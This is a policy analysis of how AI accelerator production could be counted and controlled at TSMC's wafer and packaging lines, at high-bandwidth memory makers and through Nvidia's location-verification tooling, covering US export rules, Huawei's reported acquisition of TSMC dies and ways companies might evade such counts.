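By this estimate, the AI chips used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's fuller methodology gives slightly lower shares of 87%, 90% and 10%. In both versions the AI chips took close to 400,000 logic wafers, and the main difference is in total wafer production. The fuller methodology assumes a shorter delay between making a wafer and selling the chip, so it uses the total from a later year, about 3.8 million wafers instead of 3.2 to 3.5 million.

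Outside estimates mostly support Epoch AI's packaging figures. JP Morgan put AMD's 2025 use of CoWoS at 52,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The estimates differed more for Google's TPUs, with JP Morgan at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan counted everything Google's partner Broadcom ordered.

These estimates describe the industry well, but they are too imprecise for inspectors, who would need TSMC's own records. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. The forbidden run in the earlier example needed only 30,000 H100s.

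### Where to count and where to control

In CoWoS, once the processor dies and memory stacks are on the interposer wafer, TSMC cuts the wafer into units, mounts each on a base called a substrate and tests the result. Nvidia's Hopper, AMD's chips, the TPUs and Trainium use a version with one continuous silicon interposer, and 95% to 99% of those packages work. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges and had lower yields at first.

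Packaging is the first point at which an accelerator exists as a single object with its memory attached, so the number of packages is close to the number of accelerators. The packaging line also handles a much smaller volume of other products. The table compares the two lines, again using the 30,000 H100s as the quantity an inspector would have to notice.

| | Advanced logic wafers | CoWoS packaging |
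|---|---|---|
| World output in 2025 | About 3.8 million wafers | About 640,000 wafers |
| The four designers' share | 10–12% | 87% to just over 90% |
| Wafers for 30,000 H100s | 600 | About 1,000 |
| Those wafers as a share of output | 0.016% | 0.16% |

The last two packaging figures assume 30 H100 packages per wafer. The processor and its six memory positions need at least 1,540 square millimetres, so at most about 45 could fit on a wafer with no waste. On these assumptions, the same hidden batch takes up a share of the packaging line ten times as large as its share of the wafer line. The wafer line also makes many other products, and Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers together.

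Epoch AI says the remaining 13% of CoWoS capacity could be chips from designers it doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, unused capacity, or an error in the model. At 30 packages per wafer, 13% of capacity would be enough for about 2.5 million H100-sized accelerators. TSMC could presumably settle the question quickly by checking its order book.

Chip designers can avoid TSMC's packaging more easily than its wafer line. Intel sells a method of joining dies through silicon bridges, called EMIB, and Samsung and independent packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor offer competing services. Packaging capacity can also grow quickly. TSMC's is set to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, roughly seven times its level three years earlier. A designer could escape a count at TSMC's packaging plants by having its dies packaged elsewhere, but it would still need TSMC to make them.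 The wafer line is therefore the best place to refuse production, although packaging is the best place to count accelerators.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC even though the United States had restricted its access to chips since 2020. It could not openly order from TSMC, but a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo could. In 2024, analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die that TSMC had made. The United States later blacklisted Sophgo, according to Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the total at more than 2 million chips, which Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies.

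If those dies were as large as an H100's and about 50 on each wafer worked, making them would have taken 40,000 wafers. That is too many to smuggle out of a factory, so TSMC must have made, tested and invoiced them as an ordinary order. Its production records could have been accurate except for the customer's name.

A count at TSMC's packaging plants would probably not have helped either, since the dies seem to have left TSMC before anyone attached memory to them. Comparing the number of large dies TSMC shipped with the number of finished products the declared customer packaged and sold might have exposed the scheme, because up to 2 million dies would have been unaccounted for.

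TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, according to Reuters' sources, as relayed by Tweakers. The legal maximum can be twice the value of the transactions, and Applied Materials paid that maximum, about $252 million, in a separate case in February 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Under that limit, a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in sales, or about $250 for each of 2 million dies, which is plausible for silicon of this kind.

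### What the foundry rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued the rule that followed. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier guidance had failed. That guidance told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but a customer could order a die just under the transistor limit and have a packaging company combine it with others later. Foundries also struggled to check what customers told them, because their contracts could forbid them to examine a design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be.

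BIS therefore stopped relying on the customer's word. The rule applies to any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The company must then follow the licensing rules for those chips unless it can show one of three things:

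1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Alphabet, AMD and Amazon. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agrees to supply information about itself.
2. The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside those embargoed countries and Macau, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
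3. One of 24 approved packaging companies did the packaging and makes the same attestation. The list includes ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The foundry calculates the count by multiplying the area of each advanced die in the package by the transistor density its process can achieve, then adding the results. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 30 billion, and one the size of an H100 counts as 81 billion. Adding the dies together closes the old loophole, because two dies of 25 billion in one package now count as 50 billion.

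Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips they make for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities. It includes a questionnaire for spotting shell companies, with questions on whether the customer lacks a website, has a freight forwarder as its final destination, or is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead.

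Approved designers are exempt from these reports. BIS learns the quantities that a Taiwanese start-up orders from TSMC, but the rule doesn't require TSMC to report how many processors it makes for Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the rule's aim as keeping chips from China, and the exemption is sensible for that purpose. But a safety regime would need the approved designers' production figures most.

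### Changes and enforcement since 2025

The foundry rule is still in force, but BIS has given companies more time and weakened a related rule. BIS had published that related rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips called the AI Diffusion Rule, the day before the foundry rule. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the system and has not enforced it since. Older licence requirements for China and similar destinations remain, so the foundry rule now probably matters most for shipments there.

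Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would have kept its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

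There is little public evidence of enforcement. Miller & Chevalier's examples of recent BIS cases include none against a foundry, but one is similar. The design-software company Cadence paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures after selling to an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university. BIS said Cadence had reason to know who the customer was.

In November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers over controls on 16- and 14-nanometre chips, the clearest sign that such rules affect its behaviour. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, describes the controls as new and says they stop fabs from relying on a customer's own specifications. The 2025 rule is based on the same principle. The pause threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized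 under the 2025 rule, so even for a television chip it must rely on the transistor count or seek a licence. A safety rule with a similarly low threshold would also cover many products unrelated to AI.

### Turning the rule into a safety requirement

The smallest useful change would be to make approved designers report as well. BIS has said it could impose reporting requirements on them if they raised security or foreign policy concerns. It already collects some figures under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), which requires companies seeking licences to sell certain chips abroad to say how many they have shipped in the United States and to certify that the exports will not delay American orders. Quarterly counts from TSMC for every designer would give officials a record of most new accelerators.

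A stricter rule could forbid TSMC to release an accelerator without a registered serial number and an approved hardware-enabled mechanism. It might work like this:

1. The designer submits its chip to a government laboratory, which checks the mechanism and records a digital fingerprint of the layout.
2. TSMC compares the layout with the fingerprint before it makes the photomasks.
3. When it tests the wafer, TSMC writes a permanent identity into each working die.
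4. At packaging, TSMC records which dies went into which accelerator and enters its serial number in a register, along with the buyer.
5. Inspectors check that every die is in a registered accelerator, in storage, at an approved packaging company or destroyed.

The last step is the hardest. If 400,000 wafers each hold 63 large dies and 50 of them work, the factory produces 20 million good dies a year and about 5 million rejects. A 1% error in the count of good dies would be 200,000 dies, enough for more than six of the forbidden runs. Working dies would be even easier to hide among the rejects. Designers routinely sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so a die marked as scrap may still work quite well. Inspectors would have to follow individual dies and watch the scrap being destroyed.

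A designer could also get around the threshold by keeping each package under 30 billion transistors and connecting more of them by cable. About three such packages would match the transistor count of one H100. They would train a large model less efficiently, but a developer might accept that if the rule were burdensome enough.

Even if TSMC honestly followed all five steps, it could confirm that a chip matches an approved design, but not that the mechanism resists a determined attacker. It would not control the firmware that the designer or owner loads later, and it would learn nothing new about what happens to a chip after the sale. The first chips with the mechanism would also take time to arrive, because CSIS notes that major changes to a chip typically take two to three years from concept to validation.

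Export law does not cover chips bought for use in the United States, but Congress could set conditions on importing accelerators. Taiwan could go further and regulate their production, whoever the buyer is.

### Taiwan's interests and its exposure

Taiwan has reasons to cooperate with a safety regime. It already controls some of TSMC's exports, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own restricted list. A central role in the regime would give other countries one more reason to care about Taiwan's security.

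Taiwan would be wary of giving up control, however. TSMC's yields and its customers' orders are among its most valuable secrets. The US government bought almost 10% of Intel in August 2025, so a rule that sent TSMC's records to Washington would give them to a shareholder of its competitor. American officials have also pressed for more production to be moved out of Taiwan. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested in September 2025 that half of the chips America uses should be made in American factories, Taiwan's chief trade negotiator rejected the idea. Taiwan might reasonably ask for an independent inspectorate and a promise that safety conditions would not become another way to move its factories abroad.

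China's claim to Taiwan complicates an international agreement, because Beijing objects to treaties that treat the island as a state. Taiwan lost its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Chip inspectors could work on similar terms if Beijing tolerated it.

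Physical threats to TSMC's factories are harder to work around. An earthquake near Tainan, where TSMC makes the H100's processor, cost the company about NT$5.3 billion in January 2025. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop production altogether. Developers would keep training on the chips they had, and TSMC would have no new ones to withhold. Existing chips would become more valuable, increasing the incentive to divert them, and designers would turn to Samsung and Intel. A regime with rules only for TSMC would then have to extend them to those companies' factories during a crisis. It would be safer to introduce the same registration and inspection at Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants from the start, even though they make few of the relevant chips today.

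## High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

TSMC cannot finish an accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes. Their sales could provide a second count of new accelerators, kept outside TSMC and mostly under a different government. The United States has also restricted HBM exports since December 2024, which provides some evidence of how a memory shortage affects a country that can still get processors.

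### How a stack is built and why processors wait for it

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of every computer. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the silicon thinner than a human hair, so that the copper comes through the back, and stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die that communicates with the processor. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry data through the stack. A stack of the HBM3E generation has 1,024 data lines to the processor, while a memory chip in a PC has 8 or 16. Only advanced packaging such as CoWoS can fit that many.

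One bad layer can ruin a whole memory stack. If each of twelve layers goes on correctly 99% of the time, only about 89% of stacks work.

Huawei sells its Ascend 950 processor with two kinds of memory, which shows why bandwidth matters. According to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, the design peaks at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The 950PR version reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory and the 950DT reads 4. To stay busy, the processor must therefore perform this many operations on each byte it reads:

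- 950PR: 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹²) = 625
- 950DT: 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹²) = 250

The 950DT, which Huawei markets for training, could run a training step that performs 300 operations per byte at full speed. The 950PR would reach only 48% of its peak on the same step because it would spend the rest of the time waiting for data. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number so often that either version could run them at full speed. Other steps, such as updating the model's weights, perform so few operations per byte that any processor would have to wait for data.

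Training also needs a lot of memory capacity. In a common set-up, each model parameter takes about 16 bytes, which hold its value, its latest gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and some running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 H100s, before the run stores anything else.

### Three makers and a growing share of the cost

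SK Hynix earned half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Share of HBM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the broker Bernstein puts Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. A fourth supplier will not appear quickly. Chinese firms are trying to make HBM, but Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found none producing it in volume. Even the established makers' main new factories will not start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期*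 (2026).

Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share probably did rise, but if every price estimate were off in the least favourable direction, it could have fallen from 62% to 54%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Spending on HBM rose partly because newer chips have much more of it. Nvidia's B300, from its Blackwell generation, has 288 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80.

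### The export control of December 2024

Until the end of 2024, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for chips of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that gap. BIS said it wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips, which it said relied on imported HBM.

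The control depends on how much bandwidth the memory provides for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area

BIS requires an export licence for HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each stack on an H100 supplies about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 121 square millimetres, or 5.5 per square millimetre. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production when it set the limit exceeded it. BIS limited density rather than each stack's total bandwidth because designers could have avoided a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

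Under the foreign direct product rule, SK Hynix and Samsung need a licence to ship HBM to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS refuses by default unless the buyer and its parent company are both based outside those countries. A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery elsewhere, because a separate clause covers its foreign operations.

BIS also tried to stop China from making HBM. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists tighter restrictions on HBM manufacturing equipment in the same package. BIS changed its definition of advanced DRAM as well, because factories could stack dies for greater density without crossing the old limit.

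There are three main exemptions:

1. Memory already packaged with a processor comes under the rules for the finished chip, so HBM can still enter China inside a licensed accelerator. The H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025, reportedly for Chinese customers, contain about 99 million gigabytes of it.
2. American and allied companies may send less advanced HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, to packaging plants in China that such companies own and operate. They must track the stacks they send and get back, and resolve any discrepancy or report it to BIS.
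3. A temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, gives companies with production steps in China time to adjust.

The first exemption became contentious when the memory shortage worsened. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar argued that the shortage would limit licences for the H200, because exporters must certify that sales to China won't cause shortages in the United States. Nvidia replied that it could fill all approved orders without affecting other customers, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*.

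### What happened to Chinese accelerators

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM control. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese buyers that month, most or all of them during those four weeks. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, according to Epoch AI, so the shipments were enough for up to 1.75 million 910Bs. That is close to the 2 million or more dies that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC.

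Purchases then appear to have dropped sharply. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. The unattributed share fell to 15%, or about $940 million, in the next quarter. Other buyers or errors in the estimate always account for some of it, but the fall fits the timing of the control.

By autumn 2026 the stockpile no longer seemed enough. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei e Cambricon alzano i prezzi*. Its rival Cambricon reportedly raised prices by 20–30%. The same article says Chinese firms can pay several times the price outside China for HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory. Smugglers bring HBM in through Hong Kong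 and attach it to decoy processors, perhaps to exploit the exemption for packaged memory.

This evidence does not show how many accelerators the control prevented Huawei from building, because HBM is scarce everywhere and SMIC's low yields also limit Huawei's output. Micron has sold all its 2026 supply, and Samsung had orders for its full capacity early in the year. The control probably had little effect on Chinese production while the stockpile lasted, but a much larger effect in 2026.

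### Using memory to check chip production

A memory maker could refuse to supply a chip designer that broke a safety rule. This penalty would be far more precise than cutting off ASML's support for TSMC, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips and few other customers would suffer. But stacks already installed need no servicing, so a refusal would affect only future chips. SK Hynix also cannot stop a training run or see what a processor stores in its memory.

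The makers' shipping records would probably be more useful. If all three reported how many stacks they had sold to each customer, inspectors could calculate the largest number of accelerators that anyone could have built:

most accelerators = (stacks shipped − stacks in storage) ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

Suppose the three companies report shipping 10 million 36-gigabyte stacks for Nvidia's B300, which needs eight stacks per chip. Suppose also that inspectors find 400,000 of those stacks in storage and TSMC says 97% of packages work.

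- Stacks used: 10,000,000 − 400,000 = 9,600,000
- Packages started: 9,600,000 ÷ 8 = 1,200,000
- Working accelerators: 1,200,000 × 0.97 = 1,164,000

If Nvidia declared only 1 million, it would have to explain where the memory for another 164,000 went. Smaller discrepancies are harder to judge. If the true yield were 98%, there would be 12,000 more accelerators. A B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the extra 12,000 would match the 30,000 H100s in the forbidden run. Inspectors would need to count the failed packages themselves rather than rely on the yield TSMC reported.

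They would also have to check how much memory each accelerator contains. The same shipment would be enough for a third more chips if each used six stacks instead of eight, though each chip could hold less data.

The check would still be useful, because a designer that had its chips packaged outside TSMC would have to buy HBM anyway. Memory records could also have raised the question of where Huawei was getting its dies, since Chinese customers were buying enough stacks for well over a million large processors. SMIC's production would have accounted for some of the dies, but a full answer would have required figures from SMIC.

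Analysts already make rougher versions of this calculation. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) tracks each maker's output and major buyers' demand every quarter. Bernstein based its estimate for the third quarter on South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM. These statistics give value and weight rather than gigabytes. Kwon reports that Samsung's September exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung's newest memory had become more competitive. The statistics also show only the first destination. Malaysia received 22% of that month's HBM exports, and an inspector would still need to know which customer those stacks were for.

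### Designs without HBM, stockpiles and missing makers

A developer could avoid the count by using accelerators without HBM. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, reads about 1.8 terabytes a second from ordinary graphics memory, roughly half the H100's rate. Its memory chips supply less than 1 gigabyte a second per square millimetre, so the American HBM control doesn't apply to them. But the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that join data-centre GPUs, so a large training run would be slow and awkward. Better software can make up for some of the lost bandwidth. OhmyNews describes merging several operations so that intermediate results never go back to memory, and storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the data to be read.

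Other designs keep data in memory on the processor itself, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The first processor from the American company Groq has 230 megabytes, so the 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model would fill about 70,000 of them. Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor the size of a whole wafer with 44 gigabytes. Cerebras has trained models by keeping their weights in ordinary memory outside the processor. TSMC makes these wafers, so a count at the foundry would include them, though a count of HBM would miss them.

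Extending the reports to all DRAM would cause new problems. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 88% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, and the Chinese maker CXMT had 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A rule that reached nearly all output would need China's cooperation, and inspectors would have to pick out AI servers from a vast number of phones and PCs.

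Stockpiles would make any reporting scheme unreliable in its first years. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the GPU-related raw materials Nvidia held in January 2026, which would put Nvidia's HBM stock at roughly $1.4 billion. At an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, that would be enough memory for about 330,000 B300s. Inspectors would have to count existing stocks when the scheme began, including any held by memory makers, packaging firms and brokers.

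All three makers would also have to report. If Micron supplied 18% of the 10 million stacks in the example and did not report, inspectors would miss enough memory for 225,000 B300s. Exempting a maker because its market share is small would also be risky, since Samsung more than doubled its share in a year.

### South Korea's position

South Korea has authority over two of the three makers, and those two had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A Korean reporting law could therefore cover most new HBM without relying on the foreign direct product rule. The United States has authority over Micron, but Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so inspectors would need access there as well.

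South Korea might hesitate to let the United States run the scheme. When the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers for information about their inventories and customers in 2021, Korean officials expressed concern, and Samsung and SK Hynix left out sensitive customer details. A register of HBM sales would include those details, and Micron, a direct competitor, is American. South Korea would have good reason to insist that it collect the data itself or that the data go to an independent body that published only totals.

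South Korea also bears more of the burden of American controls than some allies do. The December 2024 package exempted several countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, from its new rules on foreign-made equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on American permission for equipment, so the South Korean government has reason to avoid a dispute with either the United States or China.

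The HBM export control has probably cost Samsung and SK Hynix little so far, because American designers have bought almost all the HBM the two companies could make. But *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that current investment will lead to overcapacity. The companies would then have unsold memory and a large Chinese market closed to them, and the South Korean government would find it harder to support further restrictions on whom they may supply.

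## Nvidia and the other designers: tracking where chips are

An accelerator's designer can sometimes find it after it has left the packaging plant. Memory makers and TSMC cannot, though they could help inspectors count new accelerators. Nvidia decides which circuits its GPUs contain and can change their software for years after a sale, so it can make a chip identify itself on request. In November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run software that can show where their GPUs are. By then Congress was close to requiring a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Both steps aim to stop smuggling to China. A safety regime would need a similar record of where chips are, but mostly for those inside the United States.

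### Why a mechanism has to come from the designer

Each chip needs its own secret key, stored where the owner cannot read it, and the designer decides whether the chip's architecture includes such storage. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. The designer also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, and signs it with a separate key that the company keeps secret. A well-protected chip will not run firmware without a valid signature. The designer's drivers connect the chip to the owner's operating system.

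To remove a mechanism from the firmware, an owner would therefore have to forge the designer's signature or find a flaw in the hardware. TSMC could write the secret key into each die, but the key would be useless without firmware to control when the chip signs.

Firmware also gives the designer some influence over chips already in use, which suppliers earlier in the chain don't have. Nvidia could write an update for an H100 that it sold in 2023. The owner could decline to install the update, but might then miss security fixes and support for new software, and Nvidia could refuse to sell the owner more chips.

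Designers already use similar features for commercial reasons. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), some chip firms sell operating licences that let them switch off certain features remotely, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS argues that Nvidia, Intel and AMD are best placed to develop such mechanisms for AI chips because they have the engineers and the technology. It also warns that commercial mechanisms rarely protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A government trying to hide a training run would have both the resources and the access.

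### Designers that sell their chips and designers that keep them

Nvidia and AMD sell most of their accelerators to other companies, so a government can attach a condition to the sale, and the seller can report on a buyer whose interests differ from its own. Google and Amazon install most of their TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centres, where they use the chips themselves or rent them out. Epoch AI's estimate of 441,000 TPUs for Google in the first quarter of 2026 indicates roughly how many chips can enter service without an ordinary sale.

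Export rules do not cover chips installed in the United States, so they miss much of Google's and Amazon's fleets, along with the Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft or Meta buys for American data centres. Congress could cover those GPUs with a domestic law on sales of AI chips. For Google's and Amazon's fleets, the law would have to apply at another point, such as when a chip enters the country or when its owner first switches it on.

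Google also trains frontier models. If it designed the mechanism, held the signing keys and ran the chips, relying on its reports would still mean trusting the developer, which a compute-level guarantee is supposed to make unnecessary. An outside body would have to check the firmware and collect the signed reports itself.

Google's situation is changing, however. Broadcom disclosed in late 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic had ordered about $21 billion of TPU systems. Sales like these would bring more TPUs under a rule written for Nvidia.

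### Design partners and design software

Google defines the architecture of its TPU, and Broadcom turns much of it into a physical design, supplies circuits that move data on and off the chip, and arranges production with TSMC. Marvell and Alchip do similar work for Amazon. These partners know how many chips they order, so they could provide another count of them. They could also put a protected key into the silicon, but Google and Amazon would still have to write firmware that used it.

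Almost all designers depend on software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens, a German company that runs its chip-design software business from the United States. The software turns a description of a chip's logic into a layout of billions of transistors and checks the layout against the foundry's rules.

The US government briefly used this dependence against China in 2025. In late May the Department of Commerce told the three companies that they needed licences to sell design software there, and Synopsys ordered its staff in China to halt sales and services. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed in trade talks to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. A few weeks without new software could delay Chinese designers, but a processor takes years to develop, and they could keep using much of the software they had already installed.

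A government could make the same companies withhold software from any designer that left out an approved mechanism. This would be slow, since it would affect only future chips. It would also be hard to check, because designers run the software on their own computers and the supplier does not normally see the finished layout. TSMC receives the layout anyway, so it would be better to inspect it there. The requirement might also not last. In 2025 Washington gave up the licences in exchange for rare earths, and any safety condition attached to them would have ended too.

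### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It presents the tool mainly as a way to keep data centres running smoothly. According to Nvidia's technical description, the customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent collects data such as each GPU's temperature, power consumption, errors and utilization, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can see all its GPUs on one dashboard.

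The agent can read data but cannot change how a server is set up. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the tool to disable a GPU.

On newer chips, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia has certified.
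3. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The service reports a pass or a fail. It repeats the check every day or whenever the customer asks.

This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, support the monitoring but not the attestation, so an inspector would have less protection against a server that sent false data about them. A successful attestation proves only that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. A Blackwell GPU smuggled into Shenzhen would still pass if its firmware were unaltered, so Nvidia needs a separate check to locate it.

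### From a voluntary tool to a condition of sale

Fleet Intelligence was at first optional, and Jacobs doubted that a voluntary tool would do much to prevent smuggling. But in November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could withhold that access from a company that refused. The tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

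On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say how it would establish a chip's location in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not announced a penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply.

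Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the announcement gives no total for comparison. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the rough total is about 7 million packaged chips.

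- Share if Nvidia counts packages: 100,000 ÷ 7,000,000 = 1.4%
- Share if it counts dies: 100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1.0%

Nvidia has shipped many more chips since then, so the tool probably covers around 1% or less of its recent GPUs in use. The new requirement will raise that share, but it will not apply to American neoclouds or to hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power for frontier training in the United States.

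### Finding a chip by the delay of its signal

Satellite navigation is of little use for finding a chip. GPS signals are too weak to reach most data-centre halls, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS considers measuring signal delay more promising. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

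No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spends at most 5 in each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres (5 × 300), or 1,000 kilometres (5 × 200) if the signal went entirely through ordinary fibre.

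| Round trip | Limit through fibre | Limit at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks the location of GPUs in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to travel there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

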